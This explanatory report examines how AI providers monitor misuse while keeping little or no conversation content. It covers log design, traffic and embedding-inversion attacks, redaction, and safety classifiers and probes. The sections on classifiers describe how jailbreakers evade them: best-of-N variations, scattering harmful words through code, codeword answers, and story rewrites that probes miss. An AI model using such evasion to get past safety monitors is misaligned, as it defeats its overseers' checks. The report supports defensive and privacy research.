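# Overseeing AI use without keeping the content

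## What oversight logs are for and what it means to leave content out

Companies that run AI models for other organisations keep records of how people use them. These oversight logs help a company stop misuse, work out what happened after an incident, and answer courts, regulators and users who want an explanation. They usually include people's messages and the model's answers, which many business customers do not want kept. A hospital or law firm, for example, would like its text deleted as soon as the model has answered. The large AI companies offer some of these customers zero data retention (ZDR), an arrangement that promises roughly this. The company must still catch the occasional customer who uses the model to attack someone else's network, using a log that leaves out the conversation.

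In this report, the provider is the company that runs the model. The customer is the organisation that holds an account, and the users are its staff or clients. Content means the text, images and files that a user sends to a model, and what the model returns, including its reasoning and its calls to tools such as a search engine. Metadata means the other facts about a request: its time, account, network address, length and model version. A content-free log holds only metadata and results computed from content, such as a score for how dangerous a prompt looks.

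Contracts partly determine what counts as content and what counts as metadata. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, lets business customers supply a template that sets the form of an answer, and it classes the template as system data rather than customer content. In *API and data retention*, Anthropic warns health-care customers of its Claude models to keep patient information out of such templates, because it stores them separately and protects them less. If a customer puts a patient's name in a template's field label, the rules for deleting content may not cover it.

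### The path of a request

Suppose an employee of an insurer pastes a client's medical report into an AI assistant and asks for a summary. The insurer's software may well save a copy in its own database before sending the text to the provider. If the insurer buys access through a reseller, the reseller may save another copy, and the provider controls neither.

The provider's server checks the account and records the time and length of the request, which it needs for billing anyway. Programs called classifiers then read the content and return a score or label for a kind of harm, such as 0.02 for malware. Microsoft runs these checks in real time on both the prompt and the answer, and filters according to set thresholds. The score can stay in a log long after the text is gone.

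Next the model processes the prompt. Many requests open with the same long instructions, so providers save the model's intermediate calculations in a cache and reuse them. OpenAI may hold these, in encrypted form, for up to 24 hours on the machines that run the model. Encryption scrambles data, and whoever holds the key, a secret number that unscrambles it, decides who can read it. Anthropic keeps its cache in memory along with hashes of the text. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint computed from data, and nobody can calculate the data from it. Identical texts give identical hashes, so a system can recognise a repeat without storing the original. On some models, Google moves overflow from its cache to disk by default for up to 24 hours. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* gives the commands customers can use to switch this off.

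Content reaches more systems if the model uses a tool. When a Gemini model uses Google Search, Google logs the queries derived from the prompt and keeps them for up to three days. When it uses Google Maps, Google stores prompts and output for 30 days. Customers cannot disable logging for either tool. Other companies set their own rules for the tools they run.

The answer then goes back to the insurer, and the provider may keep two kinds of copy. The first is application state, which is whatever a feature needs to work later, such as a saved conversation or an uploaded file. OpenAI keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date the customer has set. The second is the abuse-monitoring log, which is made for oversight and at OpenAI may contain prompts, answers and the classifiers' output. A provider that promises to keep no content must therefore deal with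 caches, tools and saved files as well as the log.

### The four jobs of oversight

Oversight consists of four jobs, which need content at different times. The provider stops a harmful request while the text is still in the machine's memory, so it needs the content for seconds. To find patterns of misuse, it has to connect requests that may each look harmless, so it must keep some record of each request after it ends. An incident investigation starts when somebody reports harm, perhaps weeks later. The investigator needs to know which account was responsible, what requests it sent and what the model returned, including details that nobody thought worth recording at the time. Finally, the provider has to answer to outsiders, such as a court, a regulator or a customer who appeals against a suspension. They need the facts and a reason to believe the provider's version of them.

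Microsoft monitors the OpenAI models on Azure, its cloud service, in nearly this order. Classifiers label harmful text. A second system scores each customer by the frequency and severity of the labelled text, and by signs of intent such as repeated attempts to get round the safeguards. Another AI model reviews a sample of what these systems flag, and an employee may read the text if that review is inconclusive. Microsoft then emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem. Only human review requires stored conversations, and Microsoft lets some customers opt out of it. Microsoft concedes that detection "may be less accurate" for them, but gives no figure.

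In a content-free design, an automated check sends the provider's staff a safety signal, which is a label with a category and a severity, without the content itself. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes signals of this kind. An analyst might see only "cyber attack, high" next to an account number.

### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider does not store content after processing the request, apart from stated exceptions. The provider's software still reads all the content. Classifiers run as usual, and Anthropic keeps the classifier results even for customers with a ZDR agreement.

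ZDR has significant exceptions. Even under ZDR, Anthropic may keep a conversation for up to two years if its automated systems flag it. Providers keep images that look like child sexual abuse material, which they must report by law. ZDR does not cover features that depend on storage, and Anthropic mostly does not block them, so a developer who sends a file through the wrong interface loses ZDR coverage without getting an error message. Retention is compulsory for some of the strongest models. OpenAI may also withdraw ZDR from a model for a particular customer, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

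ZDR is available only to businesses that the provider approves. It never applied to the consumer versions of ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Anthropic excludes its consumer plans too. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains that deleted chats on those plans can take up to 30 days to leave the company's systems, and that flagged chats can stay for two years.

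The table shows providers' policies as of December 2026 for business customers who use models through an API. It draws on the providers' own documents, including Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Google Cloud's abuse-monitoring rules, and *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which sells other companies' models through Bedrock.

| Provider | Content kept for oversight by default | Under ZDR or the nearest equivalent |
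|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Prompts and answers, up to 30 days | None in the abuse log, except images flagged as apparent child abuse |
| Anthropic | Prompts and answers, up to 30 days; if flagged, up to 2 years (scores up to 7) | None unless flagged; the strongest models require 30 days unless Anthropic agrees otherwise |
| Google Cloud, most Gemini models | Prompts that classifiers find suspicious, up to 90 days | None, if the customer has an exempt contract, turns off caching and avoids features that store content |
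| Microsoft Azure | Samples of flagged prompts and answers, for human review | None; automated checks continue |
| AWS Bedrock | Most OpenAI models: flagged traffic, up to 30 days. Claude Fable 5 and 5.1: all traffic, up to 30 days | None for eligible customers (for Claude Fable, only until 31 December 2026), except apparent child abuse images |

Defaults differ even within one company. Google Cloud logs only suspicious prompts for most Gemini models, while the Gemini API, a separate Google service for developers, keeps all prompts, context and output for 55 days, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*. Microsoft's privacy page doesn't include a retention period for the samples it stores, but Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee, put it at up to 30 days in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*.

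### Reasons for not keeping content

Stored conversations can leak. In early 2026, a security researcher found that Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes questions on to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had left its database open to almost anyone. The researcher could read 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, including complete chat histories, 404 Media reported. Some of the messages asked for help with suicide, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026). The OECD's incident database entry, *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026), lists 406 million records and 18 million users, so the exact size of the leak is uncertain. In October, the reseller 302.ai was found to have exposed 17.6 million files. These included more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data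 Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), though nobody confirmed that a malicious party had gained access.

Both leaks happened at companies between the user and the provider, so ZDR at the provider would not have prevented either. An experiment by the security firm Dragos looked for leaks at the providers themselves. From July to November 2026, HD Moore and colleagues sent about two million prompts to AI services, each containing a unique fake secret, such as a password or a cloud access key, and watched for attempts to use the secrets. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this exposed breaches at three providers, none of which had known about them. *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, by KBY Technologies, reports that some of the stolen prompts had carried a ZDR flag. The providers may have ignored the flag, or the thieves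 may have read requests as they passed through, in which case deleting the prompts afterwards would not have protected them.

Stored chats also attract legal demands. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) warns that police, employers and courts may get access to them. A provider cannot hand over chats it has deleted, but a court can order it to preserve chats it would otherwise delete.

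Some customers have no right to agree to storage. A lawyer owes confidentiality to clients who never saw the provider's terms, and a hospital owes it to patients. Microsoft offers its opt-out partly for customers who conclude they are not allowed to let it store and read their prompts. The Next Web notes that in Europe, storage by the provider is awkward to approve under data protection law and the rules for health and financial records.

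People who think somebody might be reading may also leave out an important symptom or move to a tool that nobody oversees. This effect is harder to document than a leak because it consists largely of questions people did not ask.

### Reasons for keeping it

Some misuse is not visible in any single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets out the 30-day rule that OpenAI and many customers opposed in 2026. It gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Anthropic argues that espionage and extortion campaigns also become visible only when classifiers can look across many requests. According to The Next Web, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters another example. A user asks about a flaw in the software that some company runs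 and, in a separate conversation, asks how remote access works and which security products would detect it. An honest researcher might ask either question, but together they look like preparation for an attack. OpenAI and Anthropic agree about this problem but disagree about who should hold the text.

Storing content also lets a provider check it again later. A classifier that ran in June could detect only the attacks its makers knew of then. If analysts learn of a new technique in July, the provider can search the June conversations again with a better classifier, but only if it kept the text and not just the scores. Stored text also makes mistakes easier to find. A reviewer who opens a flagged conversation about poisons may find that the user was writing a novel, and can use the case to correct the classifier.

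Keeping the content also helps the accused customer. If a suspension rests on a two-word label, the customer will struggle to contest it and the provider will struggle to check whether the label was right. The customer can offer its own records, but it may have deleted them innocently, and a dishonest customer will choose which to show. People outside the arrangement may need the content too. A fraud victim, for example, may need to prove what the model wrote for the fraudster, and if nobody kept the conversation, a court has to decide the case without it.

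Storing conversations does not have to mean that staff read them. Anthropic says its staff cannot read retained conversations by default. A few approved reviewers can open those that automated systems have flagged, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Microsoft's reviewers need a manager's approval and work from secured computers. Such controls address much of the fear of surveillance, if customers trust them. They reduce the risk of a leak but do not remove it, and they do not protect stored conversations from a valid court order.

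### An invented provider

How the two sides balance depends on numbers that providers seldom publish, so this example uses invented round numbers. A provider has 100,000 business accounts, each of which sends 100 requests a day, for a total of 10 million. Ten accounts are being misused, perhaps by a rogue employee or someone with a stolen password. In each of the ten, 50 of the daily requests serve the misuse and the rest are the customer's ordinary work. The provider does not know which ten accounts are being misused.

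Misuse then accounts for 500 requests a day, or one in 20,000. If the provider keeps all content for 30 days, it holds the content of 300 million requests at any moment, of which 15,000 involve misuse. A leak would also expose the other 299,985,000.

Rarity on this scale also makes it hard for classifiers to single out harmful requests. A classifier's false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Even a rate of one in a thousand produces about 10,000 false alarms on the 9,999,500 harmless requests of a single day. A provider that keeps the text can have a person or a second model review some of them later, but a provider that deletes it has to sort them using only what it recorded while the text was still in memory.

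## Choosing what to record in place of the content

A provider that deletes the text has to choose which facts about it to record while the request is still in memory. The candidates range from the time of the request to a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the whole text. The table lists them roughly from least to most revealing and shows which of the four jobs each one helps with. Token counts measure length in tokens, the words or parts of words that models process and providers charge for.

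| Field | Jobs it helps with | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Time and account | Finding patterns, investigating, answering outsiders | Who was working and when, such as a law firm's busy night before a deal |
| Network address | Finding patterns, investigating | Rough location; which accounts share a connection |
| Token counts | Finding patterns, investigating | The likely kind of task |
| Names of tools called | Finding patterns, investigating | The steps of the work, and the subject if a tool has a name like "dosage lookup" |
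| Classifier scores | Stopping requests, finding patterns | How close the text came to each kind of harm |
| Category labels | All four | A judgement about the user, which may be wrong |
| Machine-written summaries | Finding patterns, investigating, answering outsiders | The gist, including confidential facts |
| Redacted text | Finding patterns, investigating, answering outsiders | Everything except the details that a filter recognised |
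| Embeddings | Finding patterns | Often most of a short text, sometimes all of it |

A log without raw text can still hold a lot of content. We can compare its fields by how many bits each can hold, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A label that combines one of 20 categories with one of four severity levels has 80 possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 80, or about 6.3 bits. A sentence of 70 characters takes up 560 bits as plain text. An embedding of that sentence from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small model is a list of 1,536 numbers, which at the usual 32 bits each takes up 49,152 bits. Nobody can rebuild the sentence from the label, but the embedding has far more room than the sentence needs.

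This count is an upper limit on how much information a field can reveal. It does not measure harm, since a single bit that records whether someone asked about HIV treatment can be very damaging.

### Metadata that gives away the topic

Token counts can reveal what kind of task someone gave an AI, because different tasks have different lengths. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, sent 60 prompts in six categories to ten models, 100 times each, and recorded only the size, direction and timing of the encrypted data. A typical request for a summary took up 1,388 bytes, while a typical mathematics question took up 78. Using the request traffic alone, a classifier identified the category of a new prompt 51.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. Accuracy was 37.1% using the total volume of the answer,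 and 67.4% using the detailed pattern of its packets, the chunks in which data crosses a network. The experiment had only ten prompts in each category, so its traffic was much less varied than real traffic.

One of the six categories consisted of adversarial requests, and the classifier identified 71% of them from the answer traffic alone. The results imply that it also wrongly flagged about 7% of the other requests. At the invented provider, these rates would produce some 700,000 false alarms a day while catching about 355 of the 500 harmful requests. Lengths are therefore not much use for detecting misuse, even though they can expose a customer's business.

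Timing is more revealing, because chatbots usually send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it, and encryption hides the words but not the size of each piece or the gaps between them. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) at Microsoft tested whether someone watching the network could tell that a user was asking about the legality of money laundering. They put 100 versions of that question to 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the sizes and timings. They projected that if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic, an eavesdropper could find a fifth of those conversations for 17 of the models, and half for eight of them, with no false alarms.

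In its announcement, also titled *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft cautioned that these precision figures are projections from limited test data. OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft and xAI have since added protections. Microsoft's method adds filler of random length to each piece of the answer. In McDonald and Bar Or's test, it lowered the attack's score, which combines precision and coverage, from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft no longer considers the remaining risk practical. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), an earlier attack by Weiss and colleagues reconstructed the text of 27% of responses from the lengths of their tokens and inferred the topic of 53%.

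Internet companies between the user and the provider can collect these sizes and timings regardless of what the provider logs, but the provider can at least avoid making a second copy. A log kept to diagnose slow answers might record when each piece left the server, and anyone who obtained it could run the same attack. The provider could instead record only the total length and start time of each answer, which contain far less information.

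Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded teams of AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps) on ten kinds of task, such as bug fixing and contract analysis. With all information about size removed, the order and timing of the steps still identified the kind of task 54% to 59% of the time, against 10% by chance. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) attributes such identifying patterns partly to the order in which agents use tools, and links them to sensitive facts about the user.

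A log of tool names in order contains that sequence directly. Customers also name their own tools, so those names are, strictly speaking, customer text. It is safer to record each tool's general type, such as "web search" or "customer's own tool", and how many times that type was used, but not the order.

### Scores, labels and summaries

A single classifier score reveals little about the content, but a row of scores can reveal more. Suppose a provider runs 20 classifiers and stores each score to two decimal places. Each score then has 101 possible values, or 6.7 bits, so the row can hold up to 133 bits. Two requests with nearly the same row probably concern the same thing, so the row begins to work like a small embedding. Rounding the scores to tenths and keeping only those above some threshold removes most of this information, but analysts also lose the near misses they would use to adjust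 the threshold later.

Labels are the most useful field for their size, since an analyst can see from a few words what to look into. But a label can be more sensitive than the text it describes. One team at a privacy hackathon organised by OpenAI (2026) argued that inferred information can reveal more than the raw data, because patterns in language expose attributes that people never meant to share. A "self-harm" label on an account with one user is in effect a health record, and that record is false if the classifier misread a song lyric. The list of categories also limits later searches, since a harm that nobody foresaw has no label.

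Machine-written summaries solve that problem because they can describe anything, but this means they can also reveal sensitive details. A summary of the insurer's request might read "user wants a client's cancer treatment condensed for a disputed claim". It contains no name, but the insurer would still not want anyone to keep it. An attacker can also write a prompt that steers the summarising model towards a harmless-sounding description, and once the original text is deleted, nobody can check the summary against it. A form with fixed options is safer than free text, but it amounts to a set of labels. Grouping summaries across many users reduces the exposure, but an investigator can no longer trace a group back to one request.

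### What redaction leaves in place

Automatic redaction keeps the text and masks the personal details. OpenAI released a small model for this, Privacy Filter, in April 2026. It runs on a laptop, processes a whole text in one pass and marks eight categories of detail: names of private individuals, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web or network addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. The first seven apply only to details that identify or belong to a person.

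OpenAI (2026) reports in the model card that the filter found 98.0% of the personal tokens in a large synthetic benchmark, and that 94.0% of the tokens it masked were personal. These figures rose to 98.1% and 96.8% after OpenAI corrected errors in the benchmark's labels. On a service as large as the invented provider's, a filter that missed 2% of personal tokens would still leave 200,000 of them in the log every day if a tenth of daily requests contained ten each.

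The filter relies on nearby clues such as "my landline number is", so it does much worse when it has little context. When OpenAI gave it personal details with no surrounding words, it found 58% of the personal tokens overall, but only 21% of those in addresses and 32% of those in phone numbers. On a synthetic set of legal questions and medical consultations, it found 80%, but fewer than half of the tokens it masked counted as personal, partly because the dataset labels only details about the person asking. Further training on a tenth of the dataset's training examples brought both figures to 96%. A provider that serves hospitals would therefore need to tune and test the filter on hospital text, which it has promised not to keep.

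Even a perfect filter would leave most of the content. In its announcement, OpenAI shows a business email before and after masking. The names, date, phone number and project number are gone, but a reader still learns that the company has revised its rollout timeline and scheduled a product launch. None of the eight categories covers company names, so a memo naming the rival a company plans to buy could pass through unchanged. So could unreleased source code or a lawyer's trial strategy.

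If a filter masks personal data, an investigator could still read instructions for making a toxin in full, because they contain none. In a fraud or a break-in, however, the filter masks what the investigator most needs, such as the victim's name, the address of the private network or the stolen password. Redacted text suits a customer whose only worry is personal data, but not one who has asked the provider not to keep content, because the provider still keeps the rest of the text.

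### Recovering text from embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Embeddings would be very useful for oversight, because the provider could use them to spot near-copies of a prompt across accounts and to search old requests for a newly discovered attack technique. An embedding looks meaningless to a person, and many engineers have assumed that nobody could turn it back into text.

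Experiments have steadily undermined that assumption. Song and Raghunathan recovered 50% to 70% of a sentence's words in 2020, according to the history in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026), but not their order. The turning point was a method by Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. The attacker needs the embedding and access to the model that made it, and proceeds by guessing:

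1. The attacker trains a model on pairs of texts and embeddings, and uses it to make a first guess at the unknown text.
2. The attacker computes the embedding of the guess and compares it with the target.
3. A second model receives the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them, and writes a corrected guess.
4. The attacker repeats the second and third steps. If the two embeddings match exactly, the guess is almost certainly the original.

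The method's first guess was never exactly right on passages of 32 tokens, or about two dozen words. Fifty rounds of correction recovered 40.6% of the passages word for word, and keeping several candidate texts at each round raised this to 92%. The rate was 60.9% for a commercial OpenAI embedding. Length was the main obstacle. Only 8% of passages of about 81 tokens were recovered exactly, although the reconstructions still shared most of their words with the originals. The method also recovered 89% of patients' and staff's full names from short excerpts of clinical notes, into which other researchers had inserted fake names.

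In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), Seputis, Langerak and their colleagues repeated the main experiment and got 94%. They also recovered 36% of easy passwords, 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones, though passwords have little meaning for an embedding to capture. They found the attack fragile, since a model trained on passages of up to 128 tokens recovered under 5% of 32-token passages.

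The newest measurements, reported by Elaasar and Lopes (2026) in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, cover embedding models that companies sell today. They tried to reconstruct texts of 60 to 80 characters, about the length of a short question, from their embeddings. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts, 24.5% of general prompts and 9.8% of code snippets exactly, ignoring capitalization. The rates for Mistral's model were 31.6%, 18.5% and 7.0%. They allowed only five rounds of correction and kept one candidate at a time, so an attacker who used more rounds or candidates might recover more. Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about two and a half days on five graphics processors.

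Attackers also need less data than they used to. *ALGEN* (2025) reports that earlier attacks needed between 100,000 and five million sample texts, and presents one that succeeds with a few. In *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) avoided training a separate model for each kind of embedding, though they aimed to recover the key meaning rather than the exact words. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), a 2026 attack called Zero2Text needs no leaked pairs of texts and embeddings, only the ability to query the embedding model. These limits never constrained the provider, which can query the embedding model and make as many pairs as it likes.

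Blurring the numbers in an embedding makes the text harder to reconstruct. Morris and colleagues added a little random noise, which lowered search quality by 2% and cut the reconstruction score to 13% of its former value. Seputis and Langerak rounded each number to 8 bits. On one dataset this reduced the reconstruction score from 59 to 19 and left search quality unchanged, but on another the score fell only from 36 to 27. They did not retrain the attack on rounded embeddings, although a determined attacker would.

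Deleting embeddings may also fail to erase them. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 embeddings from ChromaDB, a common embedding database, and found all 500 still on the disk because the database had only marked them as deleted. They recovered a quarter of the people's names and nearly half of the places from 98 deleted biographical entries. When they encrypted the embeddings and then destroyed the key, they recovered nothing.

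Elaasar and Lopes advise giving embeddings the access controls and retention periods appropriate to the source text. A provider that has promised to keep no content would therefore compute any embeddings it needs in memory and delete them with the prompt. The probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word should get the same treatment, because researchers have reconstructed prompts from them. Engineers might otherwise store them as technical data.

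### From the investigator's question to a log entry

Almost any field reveals something, so the provider should start from the questions an investigator will have to answer. For each question, it should keep the least revealing field the investigator can use to answer it, in the coarsest form that still works. It should leave out any field that doesn't help answer one of these questions.

Suppose a company tells the invented provider that somebody broke into its network at 02:12 on 3 December, apparently with help from an AI model. The investigator needs to know which account could be responsible, whether the same person has others, what the model did and whether the provider stepped in. The provider might have recorded this entry:

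| Field | Recorded value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Account | 48210 | Who is responsible? |
| Time | 3 December 2026, 02:10 to 02:15 | Does it fit the victim's report? |
| Network address | 9c41e7 (a code) | Did this connection use other accounts? |
| Versions | Model 7.1, misuse check 14 | What could the check detect that day? |
| Length of prompt and answer | 1,025–2,048 and 513–1,024 tokens | Is somebody sending near-copies? |
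| Tools | Web search, 2 calls; customer's own tool, 1 call | Did the model act or only answer? |
| Label and score | Cyber attack, high; 0.9–1.0 | What kind of harm was likely? |
| Action | Answer stopped | What did the provider do? |

The provider computes the code for the network address with a secret key, because anyone could reverse an ordinary hash by trying every possible address. It makes an entry for every request, flagged or not, because each part of an attack may look harmless on its own.

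The label reduces the number of requests to one that an investigator can manage. If traffic is even through the day, about 35,000 requests arrive in any five minutes, far too many to investigate. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand would leave about 35 harmless requests to check, plus any real attacks it caught. The entry doesn't record which network the user asked about, so a match in time and type is a lead, not proof that the account was involved.

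This entry holds little information that depends on the content. Suppose there are 16 bands for each length, eight types of tool with counts from zero to "three or more", 80 possible labels, ten score bands and three possible actions. Together these fields can hold about 35 bits, less than five letters of plain text. But an average account makes 3,000 requests a month, so its entries for a month can hold about 105,000 bits. They could show, for instance, that a firm's work changed abruptly the week before it announced a merger.

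The provider should therefore test whether its log reveals the topics of prompts before relying on it. Its staff write 600 harmless prompts, 100 on each of six topics such as tax and medicine, and run them through the system. A colleague with a strong AI model then tries to identify each prompt's topic from the log entries alone. Random guessing would get 16.7% right. The colleague should also repeat the test with the entries shuffled so that they no longer match the prompts, to show how much success comes from guessing what people usually ask. Elaasar and Lopes did not run this control, so part of their 47.4% may reflect how predictable health questions are.

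If the colleague gets half the topics right, as Pouryousef et al. did from request traffic, the provider can widen the length bands or drop them and run the test again. The test should also cover a month of entries from one made-up customer, with a planted secret, such as a takeover target, for the colleague to find. The provider also has to repeat the test as attacks improve. A log of embeddings might have passed in 2020, when attackers could recover only a jumble of words, but would have failed three years later.

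## Checking each request before it is deleted

The scores and labels in a content-free log come from checks that run while the provider still has the text in memory. Zero data retention makes these checks' mistakes much harder to find, though it does not stop the checks or slow them down.

### Classifiers that read prompts and answers

One common kind of classifier is a small language model trained to judge text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a pair that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier judges the prompt. The other estimates, after each token of the answer, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. The system has to be fast as well as accurate. During testing, a software fault let people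 receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

Anthropic trained these classifiers without its customers' conversations. Its researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language about what to allow (explaining high-school chemistry) and what to block (purifying restricted chemicals). A language model then wrote thousands of examples of allowed and blocked prompts and answers, and the researchers translated, paraphrased and disguised them to add variety. Outside contractors supplied more harmless examples. A provider under ZDR could build a classifier in the same way.

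Sharma and colleagues tested the system on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. Claude refused 14% of them on its own and more than 95% with the classifiers. The classifiers also increased the computation needed for an answer by 23.7% and caused Claude to refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. The invented provider would refuse an extra 38,000 requests a day to stop at most 500 harmful ones.

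Attackers soon found ways around the pair of classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two. An attacker can scatter the words of a harmful question through a long computer program and tell the model to put them back together, so that the prompt classifier does not flag it. An attacker can also have the model answer in code, writing "food flavorings" for chemical ingredients, which a classifier that checks only the answer cannot decode.

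Anthropic therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. Testers found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt, but the computing required rose by half. Disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer graduate-level science questions using two such disguises, its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other.

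### Probes that read the model's activations

A provider can save most of this cost by reusing work the main model has already done. To process a token, a model computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe is a small formula that turns those numbers into a score. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations for one token, and w is a list of weights, one for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b. The function σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability of harm. Engineers find w and b by running the model on examples they have labelled harmful or harmless.

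Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open Google model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Scores fluctuate from token to token, so the probe uses a running average, which requires the system to carry only one number from each token to the next.

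Probes alone flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did. Anthropic's newer system therefore screens all traffic with a probe, sends suspicious exchanges to a classifier that reads the whole exchange, and combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of requests to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system increases computation by roughly 1%.

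The table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A serious weakness is an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
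| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The first row shows a version tuned to refuse less than the one Sharma and colleagues measured. The weakness rates are based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries, so the order of the last three designs could be due to chance. The fall in cost is much larger and more certain.

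Weapons of mass destruction are a fairly easy subject for a classifier, since few customers have an honest reason to ask about making them. Cyberattacks are harder because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report Google DeepMind's attempt to detect them from the prompt alone. They compared many probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they instructed to act as a classifier. These are the error rates for Gemini and for the probe they selected:

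| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless prompts, wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions, wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long harmless prompts, wrongly flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attack prompts, missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts, missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that build up over a conversation, missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
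| Attacks rewritten as stories, missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini. Kramár and colleagues used the probe for the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Gemini. This combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has since added such probes to its public Gemini services.

Long prompts caused the most trouble. A basic probe averages its scores over all tokens, so a short harmful request barely changes the average when it is surrounded by hundreds of thousands of harmless words. This probe missed 99% of such attacks. Some other designs use the highest-scoring tokens instead and caught nearly every attack, but one of them also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts, since a long enough text nearly always contains something that looks suspicious. The selected probe averages scores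 over stretches of ten tokens and uses the highest average. A provider that tests its probe only on short questions would not discover this problem, and under ZDR it would have no stored long prompts to check later.

The main model can also judge the conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic appends a short instruction after each answer, asking Claude whether the conversation may be harmful. This takes little extra compute because the model's calculations for the conversation are still in the cache. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These rates are measured against the stronger classifier, so they don't account for harm that both methods miss. Claude also returns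 a category, a priority score and a one-sentence explanation. A provider under ZDR could log the category and score but would have to drop the explanation, because it summarises content.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose the invented provider has a check that catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. This is better than any single cyberattack detector in Kramár and colleagues' tests managed across the board. Each day it finds 450 of the 500 harmful requests and raises the 10,000 or so false alarms that such a rate produces. The share of flags that are right is

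450 / (450 + 10,000) ≈ 4.3%

so about 23 out of every 24 flags point at an innocent request, simply because harmful requests are so rare.

Even a check that caught all 500 harmful requests would raise the share of correct flags to only 4.8%. For half of all flags to be correct, the provider would need to reduce the false-positive rate to about one in 22,000. DeepMind's selected probe, used alone, would produce around 70,000 false alarms a day. A system that flagged 0.05% of traffic, as Anthropic's did, would raise 5,000 flags a day, of which at most 500 could be correct. Anthropic's figure also covers only one area of harm. A provider that also checks for fraud, malware and extremism would get additional false alarms from each check.

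Whether this matters depends on what the provider does with a flag. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, a less capable Claude model answers instead and the user gets a notice. At the launch in June 2026, Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions and that some of the flagged requests were harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately sets the threshold low so that the classifier also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. An attacker who finds a small gap in the classifier then tends to get only these requests through.

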